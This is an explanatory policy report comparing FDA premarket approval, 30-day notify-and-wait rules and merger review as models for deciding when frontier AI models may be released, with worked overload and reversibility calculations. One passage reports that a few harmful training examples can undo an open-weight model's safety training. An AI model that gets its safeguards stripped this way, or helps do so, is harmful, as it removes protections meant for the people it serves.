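# Premarket approval and notify-and-wait review as models for deciding when AI systems may be released

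## Two kinds of review and what silence means in each

Governments review some products and business deals in advance. A drug company must convince the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Two large companies that want to merge must notify the US antitrust agencies and then wait, usually for 30 days, before closing the deal. In recent years researchers, legislators and AI companies have proposed similar reviews for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Several of the proposals explicitly follow the FDA's example, though Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, complained that the comparison had so far rested largely on vague metaphor.

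The drug rule and the merger rule differ in what the applicant may do if the reviewer says nothing. Under premarket approval, a company may not release a product until the reviewer approves it, so silence blocks the release. Under notify-and-wait, the applicant gives notice and may go ahead with the product or deal after a fixed period unless the reviewer acts, so silence throughout that period counts as permission.

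Administrative lawyers already sort laws this way. ACA-Europe, an association of the European Union's highest administrative courts, distinguishes a negative model, in which silence counts as a refusal, from a positive model, in which a claim counts as granted if the authority doesn't refuse it in time. Most legal systems use both. A procedure's name doesn't reliably show which model it follows. Agencies in Hawaii grant or deny business and development permits, but a general rule in the Hawaii Revised Statutes requires them to set a maximum time for deciding, and an application still undecided at the end of that time counts as approved.

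### Five features of a review

The default on silence is what the law lets the applicant do if the reviewer has not decided by the deadline. How much that default matters depends on four other features: the review clock, the burden of proof, the reviewer's power to block a release, and the powers that remain after release.

The review clock is the period the reviewer has to act, together with the rules on who may stop, extend or restart it. The clock often starts only when the filing is complete, so a slow agency can easily keep it from starting. Hawaii's rule guards against this by requiring agencies to specify what an application must contain and to check promptly that it is complete. Extensions can matter more than the nominal period. Under a Minnesota law, some licences take effect automatically if the agency misses its deadline. However, in the text published by the Minnesota Revisor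 of Statutes (2017), an agency can postpone this automatic approval by deciding that it needs more than 60 days, and no court may review that decision.

The burden of proof falls on whoever loses if the evidence is thin. Under premarket approval, that is normally the applicant. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a regime in which the regulator requires a firm to test its product and uses the data to decide whether the firm may proceed. They argue that the testing and the veto strengthen each other. Firms follow the agency's testing standards because they need its permission, and they test more than they otherwise would because the agency probably sets a higher bar than they would set for themselves. Under notify-and-wait, the burden is on the reviewer, who has to find the problem within the waiting period, using the applicant's filing and whatever else the staff can collect.

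Blocking power is the authority to stop a release. Some reviewers hold it themselves, and others must ask a court. *Merger Antitrust Law* (Collins 2026), a set of notes for a Georgetown law course, explains that the European Commission can block a merger on its own, whereas the US antitrust agencies need an injunction from a federal district court. An agency that needs a court must be ready to argue its case by the end of the review period, which limits how many objections it can raise.

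Regulators may also keep powers after release, such as suspension, recall or ordering further studies. Under Minnesota's law, an agency may still suspend, limit, revoke or change a licence granted by its own silence if the holder breaks the applicable rules. US agencies can likewise sue after clearing a merger. US foreign-investment review instead offers a safe harbour, a promise that the government will not normally reopen a transaction it has cleared. Powers that exist in law can also achieve little in practice. Carpenter and Ezell cite a count showing that, for drugs the FDA approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to follow-up studies five years later.

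### Delay, thoroughness and evasion

Delay is the time between a complete filing and permission to proceed, including any time that restarted clocks add. An agency can compute it from its own files for every applicant who stays to the end. The figure leaves out the work done before filing, and Carpenter and Ezell think the main cost of approval regulation lies in the experiments done at that stage rather than in the agency's decision. It also leaves out anyone who never applied because of the expected wait, so a regime harsh enough to deter all its difficult cases would have short delays on record.

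Thoroughness covers what share of filings the reviewer examines in depth and how often harm later appears in what it let through. Full reviews are easy to count, but a low figure for later harm could come from careful review, from harmless applicants, or from nobody having looked. Deterrence makes the figure even harder to interpret. Cosnita-Langlais and Tropeano (2023), in *Merger selection, evidence provision, and the timing of merger control*, built a model in which review after closing deters the most anticompetitive merger projects. An agency that deterred such mergers in practice would find few bad ones to stop, so its statistics might resemble those of an agency that made no effort to stop them.

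Evasion means reaching the market without the intended review, by breaking the rule, using an exemption, or restructuring the product or deal. The known cases are only those that someone detected. Counts of filings omit mergers that the parties never filed, and a wrongful claim to an exemption looks valid until an official checks it.

How much a regulator misses varies by industry. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a new drug is difficult to market in secret, partly because insurers generally pay only for products on an approved list. For AI, they describe several ways a regulator could miss something. It might never learn that a laboratory exists, or it might know about the laboratory but see only some of its tests. It might see every test and still miss a dangerous behaviour that the tests did not bring out. Or it might decide on a model with full information and never see the version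 that another company later modified. Very large training runs are easier to detect, because the firms that supply the computing power can notice them. Until a law defines how much retraining makes a model new, nobody can say which unfiled modified versions count as evasion.

### When filings outnumber reviewers

A simple calculation shows the effect of the default on silence when an agency has too much work. Suppose 120 filings arrive each year and the staff can fully review 80. Five percent of filings, or six a year, are for dangerous products, and a full review catches a dangerous product 80% of the time. For simplicity, assume the agency hires nobody, no applicant gives up, and reviewers never stop a safe product.

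Under premarket approval, the staff review 80 filings each year. On average, four of these are dangerous, and the staff catch 3.2 and release 0.8. The other 40 filings join a queue. After two years the queue holds 80 filings, a full year's work, so a new applicant waits a year before the staff open the file. After four years the wait is two years. On average, 38 of every 40 queued filings are harmless.

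Under notify-and-wait, no queue forms because products the staff have not reviewed can be released when the waiting period ends. If the staff choose their 80 filings at random, they again miss 0.8 dangerous products among those they review, and two more pass among the 40 they don't review, so 2.8 get through each year. If a quick first screening instead picks out every dangerous filing for full review, the reviewers catch 4.8 of the six and miss 1.2.

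| Design | What happens to the 40 filings beyond capacity | Dangerous products released a year | Dangerous share of all releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | They wait, and the queue grows every year | 0.8 | 1 in 96 |
| Notify-and-wait, random selection | They pass unexamined | 2.8 | About 1 in 42 |
| Notify-and-wait, perfect first screening | They pass after a quick look | 1.2 | 1 in 96 |

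Overload therefore delays products under premarket approval and lets them through unexamined under notify-and-wait. The last column shows that a released product is equally likely to be dangerous under premarket approval and well-screened notify-and-wait. Premarket approval releases fewer dangerous products only because it releases fewer products overall, about 77 a year against 115.

If the screening sends a share *s* of the dangerous filings to full review, 6 × (1 − 0.8*s*) of them are released each year. Random selection corresponds to *s* = 2/3, which releases 2.8. A screening that finds only half of the dangerous filings, perhaps because applicants have learned how to describe them, does worse and releases 3.6. Extra staff are a clumsy remedy, since a perfect screening would need only six full reviews a year, but the agency has no way to tell which six filings need them. Drug reviewers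 have decades of knowledge about where to look for harm, with liver damage the standard example. Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of comparable indicators of catastrophic risk one of the greatest obstacles to approval regulation for AI, and it is at least as serious an obstacle to a first screening.

A real agency, unlike the one in the example, may shorten its reviews when it is under pressure to clear its queue. If the approval agency reviewed all 120 filings but caught only half of the dangerous ones, three dangerous systems would be released each year, more than under the lottery, even though the published figures would show little delay.

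### The stages of AI release

A drug is approved on a particular date, but an AI model reaches users in stages, and any of these can count as release in the broad sense of making the model available outside the team that built it. Internal use comes first, when other staff in the company start working with the model. The company can then give limited access to chosen outsiders, or general access to the public through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. If the company publishes the weights, the numerical parameters that training produced, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has finer gradations, including access that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it further for their own purposes) and, at the most open end, publication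 of the training data and code along with the weights.

The time between release stages varies by model. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 became downloadable 264 days after its announcement, while DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 were downloadable on the day they were announced. For Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, hosted access began at announcement in July 2026 and the weights followed 11 days later. A 30-day waiting period that started with hosted access would still have been running when the weights were released. The paper recommends recording four milestones for each model: announcement, hosted availability, weight availability, and the point at which a given kind of user can deploy it.

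One model can also be at two stages at once. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both products run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. A reviewer of that model would have had to judge two releases with different users and risks.

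### Why a company can cut off access but cannot recall weights

A developer that keeps a model on servers it owns or rents handles every user request. It can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, close an account, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that the developer loses all of these controls over any copy that someone downloads. The US government used the power to cut off access three days after Fable 5 launched. Its export-control order of 12 June barred foreign nationals from both new Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. It restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations after the government approved this on 26 June. On 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's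 Fable 5* (2026) reported that customers would get Fable 5 back the next day.

Even this kind of recall cannot undo what users have already done with the model's answers. It also works only if nobody has stolen the weights, a danger that Carpenter and Ezell raise for unreleased models.

Published weights are files that work without any connection to the developer. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), developers keep some operational control at release levels up to hosted access, but beyond that they can neither withdraw the model nor monitor its use. A hosting site can delete its copy, but this does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. The developer also cannot rely on the safeguards it trained into the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, report that a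 small number of harmful training examples can undo safety training, and whoever does this can share the altered version. Watermarks and fingerprints may help trace models derived from the original, but they do not allow the developer to recall it.

A model's size somewhat slows its spread. Moonshot advises running Kimi K3 on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI. Many people who can download the model therefore cannot run it. Fewer people will face this limit as hardware gets cheaper.

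How much should reversibility change the decision before release? Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, answer with a model of a regulator who must decide on an activity whose net benefit to society per period, θ, nobody knows yet. If the activity goes ahead, everyone learns θ after one period, and the regulator may then order the firm to undo it at a cost *k*. The time that follows counts *n* times as much as that opening period. The regulator will order a reversal only when the harm still to come is larger than *k*, so the expected value of letting the activity start is

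W = E[θ] + *n* · P(θ ≥ −*k*/*n*) · E[θ | θ ≥ −*k*/*n*] − *k* · P(θ < −*k*/*n*)

The sum consists of the expected result of the opening period, the later benefits if the activity continues, and the cost of reversal, *k*, if it does not. Ottaviani and Wickelgren prove that the regulator should block the activity beforehand only if it is harmful on average and *k* is above a threshold. Below that threshold, a trial is worth the risk because the regulator learns from it.

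Take a product with a 40% chance of doing 10 units of good per period and a 60% chance of doing 10 units of harm, and let *n* be 2. The opening period is worth −2 on average. If reversal does 1 unit of harm, letting the product start is worth −2 + 8 − 0.6, or 5.4, and the regulator should allow it. That value falls to zero when reversal does 10 units of harm. At 20 or more, the regulator would never order a reversal, and letting the product start is worth −6. A hosted model is closer to the first case, although the harm from reversal is far from zero when the recall affects a product with hundreds of millions of users, as Anthropic protested in June. Published weights are at the other extreme, where the regulator must decide on the average expected value alone.

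Two complications in the same model count against relying on later control. The threat of reversal can deter firms from projects that would benefit society. Firms may also deliberately make reversal expensive; Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest that Facebook's integration of its platform with WhatsApp's would make a breakup costlier. An AI developer that feared a shutdown order could go further and make reversal impossible by publishing its AI model's weights online. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani, 2022) compares authorization beforehand with withdrawal and liability afterwards, and concludes that authorization should be lenient wherever regulators use it. That advice is hard to apply to a product that nobody can withdraw.

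A law could set a different default for each stage, so that silence meant approval for access through a company's servers but refusal for publication of the weights. Z.AI, the Chinese developer whose staff wrote the open-weight framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, voluntarily followed a similar order with its model GLM-5.3. According to the framework, vetted security partners tested the model first, wider access and an API followed, and the company published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The delay is a burden for people who need the weights themselves, including researchers who study a model's internals and organisations that cannot send their data to someone else's servers.

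## How the FDA approves drugs and devices

The FDA uses both premarket approval and notify-and-wait review. A company needs the agency's explicit approval before it can sell a new drug or a high-risk device, but it may start testing either one on people if the FDA raises no objection within 30 days. Congress began requiring explicit approval for drugs in 1962, and economists still dispute how many useful medicines the change kept from patients.

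### From the first human trial to a decision

A drug company begins with laboratory work and animal studies. If the results justify trying the drug on people, the company files an investigational new drug application (IND), which contains the drug's chemistry, the animal data and a plan for the trial. Human testing then normally runs in three phases. Phase 1 tests the drug in a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 tests it in up to several hundred patients with the disease. Phase 3 usually compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients, and the FDA bases most approvals on these trials.

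The company next applies for permission to sell the drug. People who call for an "FDA for AI" usually mean this step. The agency has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review, and it can refuse to file one that isn't.

The rest of the timetable comes from the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, under which companies pay the FDA to review their applications and the agency promises to act on 90% of them by a goal date. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025* gives the goal for a drug with a new active ingredient as 10 months from the end of the 60-day filing period, or six months if the drug has priority status. The agency gives that status to drugs that could significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition. Including the filing period, the goal is about 12 months for a standard application and eight months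 for a priority one.

If the FDA misses a goal date, the drug still cannot be sold until the agency approves it. No law obliges the FDA to meet the date, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* noted, but the agency is under financial and political pressure to do so. Congress has to renew the fee programme every five years, and the agency works out the goals in consultation with the industry that pays the fees. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the FDA collected $1.458 billion in drug fees. Fees and public money together paid for the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff.

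By the goal date, the FDA either approves the drug or sends a complete response letter, which lists the deficiencies that prevent approval. The company can fix them and resubmit. The FDA aims to review a resubmission within two months if the changes are minor, such as new labelling, and within six months if they are larger. The FDA puts the first-round approval rate at 76% for priority applications and 68% for standard ones filed in fiscal 2024. The rate for standard applications filed in fiscal 2020 was 50%.

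### The 30-day rule for human trials

The notify-and-wait rule comes at the start of this process. After a company files an IND, the FDA has 30 days to review it. The review is meant to protect trial participants from unreasonable risk, according to NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024). If the FDA doesn't object within that time, the trial may begin. The FDA can stop a trial without going to court by imposing a clinical hold, which FDA's *IND Application Procedures* defines as an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one already running.

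After the FDA places a hold, a trial can no longer start by default. The company responds to the FDA's objections, and the agency aims to answer within 30 days, but even if it misses that deadline, the company must wait until the FDA tells it to proceed. Under the agency's internal manual, the 30 days begin only if the FDA judges the response to be complete (FDA, 2018). In fiscal 2025, the FDA received 239 responses to holds. Excluding 17 that were not yet due, it answered 197 of 222 (89%) on time, just short of its 90% goal.

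In fiscal 2013 the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 new INDs and put 125 of them, 8.9%, on hold within the first 30 days. Problems with chemistry and manufacturing were the most common reason, ahead of clinical concerns and animal toxicology. More than half of the held applications became active within a year.

The hold rate has varied much more at the FDA's biologics centre, which handles vaccines, blood products and gene therapies. RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024) gives rates of 26% in fiscal 2021, 22% in 2022, 13% in 2023 and 8.4% by the third quarter of 2024. Christopher Joneckis, an official at the centre, attributed the decline to early meetings with companies, staff training and new internal procedures for imposing holds. The rate could have fallen because early meetings improved the applications or because the new procedures made reviewers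 more reluctant to object.

Politics may also have played a part. In March 2023 two leaders of a House health subcommittee wrote to the centre's director, worried that it was imposing holds over issues it could have settled by talking to the company. Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023) used counts from a freedom-of-information request to show that holds on cell and gene therapies had already dropped from 147 in 2018 to 70 in 2022. Holds on ordinary drugs had meanwhile reached a 12-year high.

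The 30-day rule lets the FDA handle far more trials than it could handle full marketing reviews. Its drug centre receives about 1,500 new INDs a year. In fiscal 2025 companies filed 157 marketing applications for drugs and biologics, and each takes the agency most of a year to review. A short review is easier to justify for trials than for marketing because few people take the drug, doctors watch them for side effects, and the agency can stop the trial.

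Stopping sales of an approved product is harder. In July 2025, after three patients who had received Sarepta's gene therapies died of liver failure, the FDA put the company's trials for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy on hold. It also asked Sarepta to suspend shipments of Elevidys, an approved treatment for another form of muscular dystrophy. Sarepta refused at first, then agreed a few days later. The FDA can withdraw an approval against a company's wishes, but the procedure is slow.

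### High-risk devices and the 180-day clock

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class III, the highest-risk class, includes replacement heart valves and implanted defibrillators. A maker that wants to test such a device on patients files for an investigational device exemption, and the same 30-day rule applies. To sell the device, it submits a premarket approval application (PMA) with evidence that the device is safe and effective.

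The statute gives the FDA 180 days to decide on an application. The agency first checks that the application is complete. It aims to tell the company about any serious deficiencies within 90 days and to decide within 180 days, or 320 if it consults an outside advisory committee. It can approve the application, refuse it, or declare it "approvable", meaning that the company still has to meet some condition.

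Companies wait longer than this clock suggests. The agency counts only "FDA days", when the application is under its review, according to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. The count starts when the company submits an application complete enough to file, so earlier incomplete attempts are excluded. If the FDA sends a letter asking for major additional information, the clock stops until the company answers.

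### Agency time and applicant time

The two kinds of time are easy to separate for devices. The FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026), which covers the period to 30 June 2026, gives the average number of days to a decision for high-risk devices that did not go to an advisory committee.

| Fiscal year of application | Decisions so far | FDA days | Company days | Total days |
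|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 69 | 169 | 129 | 298 |
| 2024 | 63 | 171 | 149 | 320 |
| 2025 | 73, with 13 pending | 173 | 67 | 240 |

The drop in 2025 is probably misleading, because the slowest applications from that year are still pending and will raise the average.

Most of the variation is in how long companies take to answer the FDA. Among the 2024 applications, the fastest fifth of companies took 13 days or fewer, while the slowest fifth took 340 or more. The agency's time hardly varied. At least two-fifths of its decisions came between day 178 and day 180, and its first substantive response came on day 89 on average, one day before the target. Dividing the time this way makes the agency look somewhat better than it should, because companies use their days to answer the FDA's questions, and the figures don't distinguish necessary questions from those that mainly gave reviewers more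 time.

The current fee agreement therefore includes a goal for total time, which the agency and the companies share. The FDA reported that it met its own 180-day target for nearly every high-risk device application filed in fiscal 2023, but total time averaged 302 days against a goal of 290. MedTech Dive (2026) reported that analysts at the investment bank BTIG found a longer average of about 599 days for high-risk devices approved in the first half of 2026, up from about 402 the year before. That average covers only 23 devices, and a few outliers raised it. A draft of the next agreement, for 2028 to 2032, keeps the total-time goal for these devices at 285 days, MedTech Dive (2026) reported separately.

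For drugs, the figures only partly separate the agency's time from the company's. The FDA estimates that the median time from receipt to approval in fiscal 2025 was 8.0 months for priority drugs and 12.0 months for standard ones. That time is entirely the agency's for drugs approved in the first round, but for those that needed more rounds it also includes the months the company spent preparing its resubmission. The medians exclude drugs that were never approved. They match, to the month, the agency's goals for drugs with a new active ingredient, which it reliably meets. The agency acted on time on 38 of 40 priority applications for new drugs and biologics filed in fiscal 2024, and on 27 of the 29 standard ones that had come due.

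Drug reviews took much longer before user fees. KFF Health News reported that the average fell from 33 months in 1991, the year before the user-fee law, to 19 months in 2001. Today's medians are not strictly comparable with those averages, because a few very long reviews raise an average much more than a median, but the improvement is too large for that difference to explain. The fees also paid for more reviewers, so the faster reviews are weak evidence for what deadlines would do at an agency with no new money.

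### Do deadlines make approved drugs less safe?

The FDA says it cut review times without compromising its standards. Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, has tested that claim repeatedly. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a goal date with drugs it approved at other times, counting later safety withdrawals and boxed warnings, the most serious warning a US drug label can carry.

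The user-fee law had bunched approvals into the weeks just before the review deadline. Drugs approved in those weeks had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal and 4.4 times the odds of a new boxed warning, compared with other drugs. Both estimates were imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* listed among the near-deadline approvals the painkiller Vioxx, which left the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and the diabetes drug Rezulin, which left in 2000 because of liver damage. Janet Woodcock, the FDA's drug chief, replied that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse.

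The FDA also disputed the data, saying it could not reproduce the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. FDA official Douglas Throckmorton said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the goal date. If so, an approval close to the deadline is weak evidence that reviewers were rushing. FDA economist Clark Nardinelli raised the objections with the New England Journal of Medicine, which had published the study.

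Carpenter accepted part of the criticism and published corrected figures in July 2008, which KFF Health News summarised in *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Among drugs approved between 1993 and 2005, 15% of the 88 near-deadline drugs later had a severe safety problem, compared with 5% of the 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%. The correction meant that near-deadline drugs were about three times as likely to have such a problem, rather than nearly five times.

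In absolute numbers, this is about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. Carpenter admitted missing "four or five" boxed warnings and said the FDA had missed many too. With so few cases, each reclassified drug affects the comparison, but the corrected gap is still too large to be easily explained by chance.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) published a new analysis that also counted safety alerts, and again found more problems among drugs approved just before the deadline. In another reply from FDA economists, *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables and contained clear data errors. Using a cleaned data set and their own choice of controls, they found the relationship "neither robust nor statistically significant".

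*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 new drugs and biologics that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. It found 123 safety events affecting 71 of the products (32%): three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 FDA safety communications. The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

The one-third figure may overstate how often the review failed. Only three products left the market, and most of the other events were warnings to doctors about a risk that trials of a few thousand patients may be too small to detect. The count also depends on somebody noticing the harm and the FDA acting on it.

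Products approved close to the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of safety events of other products (confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). Products given accelerated approval, which allows a drug to be sold based on an early indicator such as tumour shrinkage, had 2.2 times the rate. However, products the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half as many events as the rest.

That last result is hard to reconcile with the idea that fast reviews are dangerous in themselves. Perhaps straightforward drugs get through quickly, while drugs with problematic data take until the goal date to review and have problems later because they were riskier from the start. Carpenter's explanation, that the deadline puts pressure on reviewers to approve, is also consistent with the findings. Nobody has assigned deadlines to drugs at random, so we can't use these studies to separate the effects of a rushed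 review from those of a difficult drug. Still, two separate groups have found the association, and the FDA economists' reanalysis is not enough to dismiss it.

### The 510(k) route and metal-on-metal hips

Most devices that the FDA reviews never go through premarket approval. Their makers instead use section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, under which they must show that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. This burden of proof is different from that of premarket approval, and meeting it often requires no clinical trial. The procedure is officially called premarket notification, but as with premarket approval, the maker cannot sell the device until the FDA responds and clears it.

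The FDA received 4,151 of these notifications in fiscal 2025, compared with 90 applications under the high-risk route. It decides 99% of the notifications within 90 FDA days. Notifications filed in fiscal 2024 took an average of 139 days in total, missing the shared goal of 124. MedTech Dive put the average total time at roughly 156 days in the first half of 2026.

The standard example of what can go wrong is the ASR XL, a hip implant from DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. A metal ball turned inside a metal cup, and the friction could release metal particles that damaged surrounding tissue. The FDA cleared it in 2005 without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 of them worldwide. In British registry data, about one in eight patients needed a second operation within five years.

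In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced the chain of equivalence claims behind a hip implant through 95 earlier devices and more than five decades, back to metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had largely abandoned. A long series of small differences can add up to a new product, even though each equivalence claim may have looked reasonable. The procedure did not require anyone to check whether the older devices had worked.

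DePuy also made a version for hip resurfacing, an operation that keeps more of the patient's own bone. That version needed premarket approval in the United States, and the FDA told the company in 2009 that its evidence was inadequate, as Barry Meier reported in the New York Times in 2012. The FDA therefore stopped one version and cleared the other because the law prescribed different routes for them. In 2016, after most makers had stopped selling metal-on-metal total hips, the FDA moved them to the high-risk route.

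### Compounding, laboratory tests and food ingredients

The 510(k) route is legal, and the FDA at least sees the product. Other exemptions let companies sell products without the FDA reviewing them.

One exception to FDA approval is compounding, in which a pharmacist mixes a medicine for a patient who needs, for example, a liquid version of a pill. The exemption can also cover operations closer in scale to a factory. In 2012, contaminated steroid injections from the New England Compounding Center caused an outbreak of fungal meningitis and other infections, with 753 cases and 64 deaths in the federal count. Congress responded in 2013 by creating a category of larger compounders that register with the FDA and accept inspections, but it did not require them to get their products approved.

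Compounders may also copy an approved drug during a shortage, which allowed them to mass-market weight-loss injections under the exemption. The FDA declared the tirzepatide shortage over in December 2024 and the semaglutide shortage over in February 2025, and its grace periods for copies ended by late May 2025. Some sellers continued to offer versions with altered doses or added vitamins, arguing that these were personalised medicines, not copies. In February 2026 the FDA said it would restrict the supply of the active ingredients to companies that mass-market such products, and named the telehealth company Hims & Hers.

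The FDA long held that laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs and runs itself, were medical devices, but it chose not to enforce its rules on them. Theranos, the blood-testing company whose founder went to prison for defrauding investors, sold most of its tests as laboratory-developed tests. In 2024 the FDA issued a rule to phase out the exemption over four years, and estimated that about 1,200 laboratories were offering roughly 80,000 such tests. A federal court in Texas struck down the rule in March 2025, reasoning that the tests are professional services, not devices. The FDA formally withdrew the rule that September.

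Laboratories can still apply voluntarily. According to the FDA, they filed six applications for high-risk tests of this kind in fiscal 2023 and four in each of the next two years. In the first nine months of fiscal 2026 they filed none, while makers of conventional test kits filed 18. The numbers are tiny, but a decline is what one would expect after the threat of mandatory review ended.

Food law goes furthest in letting companies judge the safety of their own products. Since 1958 a new food additive has needed FDA approval unless qualified experts generally recognise it as safe. A company may decide for itself that its ingredient meets this test, and it does not have to tell the FDA. *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food Determined to Be Generally Recognized as Safe* (Neltner, Alger and colleagues, 2013) examined 451 safety determinations that companies had voluntarily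 sent to the agency. In every case the people who made the determination worked for the manufacturer or a consulting firm it had hired, or sat on a panel that one of the two had picked.

These were the cases that companies chose to disclose. In 2022 hundreds of people fell ill after eating a Daily Harvest lentil dish, and more than 100 went to hospital. The suspected cause was tara flour, which the FDA had never evaluated. Two years later the agency concluded that tara flour did not qualify as generally recognised as safe. In March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., directed the FDA to explore a rule that would stop companies from declaring ingredients safe without telling the agency, and the government's regulatory agenda that year listed a proposal to make notices mandatory. A mandatory notice would still not amount to approval unless companies also had to wait for an answer.

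### Fewer staff and faster reviews

In April 2025 the health department set out to cut about 3,500 FDA jobs. It said it would spare reviewers, but more staff left through retirement and resignation. Published review times barely changed. The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* (2026), which summarises an analysis by Endpoints News, reports that the agency met nearly all its commitments on the 53 novel drugs and biologics it approved in 2025. Silverman and Pham (2026) reached the same conclusion in *It's About Time*.

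Both counts cover only approved drugs, so they can miss late applications that are still pending. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3* (2025), an analysis by RBC Capital Markets found that the FDA missed 11% of its goal dates in the third quarter of 2025, up from an average of 4%. The increase may be temporary. The FDA's own figures for applications filed in fiscal 2025 are too early to show whether it is, since the agency had decided only four of the 30 standard applications for new drugs and biologics by the end of September 2025. In its separate report on animal drugs, the FDA said that staff departures and technical problems had left its performance data for the year incomplete.

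The agency is also trying much shorter reviews. In June 2025 it announced national priority vouchers, which promise selected companies a decision within one or two months of a complete application. It named the first recipients in October and approved the first drug with a voucher in December. Downing and colleagues found fewer safety events among drugs reviewed quickly, but this is only limited reassurance about the voucher drugs. The FDA chooses them for their importance to national priorities, which doesn't necessarily mean their data are easy to judge. If their safety problems take as long to appear as those of earlier drugs, the first signs will come around 2030.

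## Laws that switched from one design to the other

Some laws have changed whether companies may go ahead if the agency hasn't objected by a deadline. Comparing results before and after such a change is a better way to judge the effect of automatic permission than comparing drug approval with merger review, because the agency and the products stay roughly the same, while drug approval and merger review differ in almost every other way too. Congress ended automatic permission for new drugs in 1962 and for new industrial chemicals in 2016, and introduced it for food packaging substances in 1997. In each case, the evidence companies had to supply, the fees they paid or the agency's budget changed at about the same time, so differences in results can't be attributed to the change in automatic permission alone.

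### Thalidomide and the 60-day clock

In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug that its maker had dissolved in a toxic solvent. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to send the FDA evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. The company could start selling the drug if the agency did not object within 60 days.

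In September 1960 the FDA gave the application for thalidomide to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. Her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be an easy case for a beginner. The sedative had been on sale in Europe since about 1957, and the American licensee, Richardson-Merrell, planned to market it as Kevadon. In an oral history interview for the FDA, Kelsey recalled that the agency had about a dozen medical officers to review new drugs, several of them half-time. Staff got a reminder on the 59th day so that no drug would reach the market by oversight, which Kelsey understood had happened once.

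A dissatisfied reviewer could declare the application incomplete and list what was missing. Kelsey did this in her first answer on thalidomide, which reset the clock to 60 days, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*. The FDA historian John Swann says in WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024) that this happened several times because Kelsey kept asking for evidence.

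Any one of three reviewers could hold up a drug. The chemist found gaps in thalidomide's chemistry data and mistakes in the company's translations from German. The pharmacologist pointed out that animals absorbed the drug poorly, so their survival at high doses proved little. Kelsey objected to the clinical evidence, which consisted of about thirty doctors' reports, many of which read more like testimonials than studies.

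In early 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the British Medical Journal about patients who had developed peripheral neuritis, a painful tingling in the arms and feet, after long-term use of thalidomide. She asked Richardson-Merrell for more evidence and then for data on pregnancy, reasoning that a drug that damaged adult nerves within months might also harm a fetus. The company had studied the drug only in late pregnancy. It offered to add warnings to the label and kept telephoning her, because it wanted to start selling the drug by Christmas, the best season for sedatives. On 30 November 1961 it told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide, which doctors had linked to birth defects. Thousands of babies in Western Europe had been affected, many with missing or shortened limbs. Richardson-Merrell withdrew its application the following March, 18 months after filing it.

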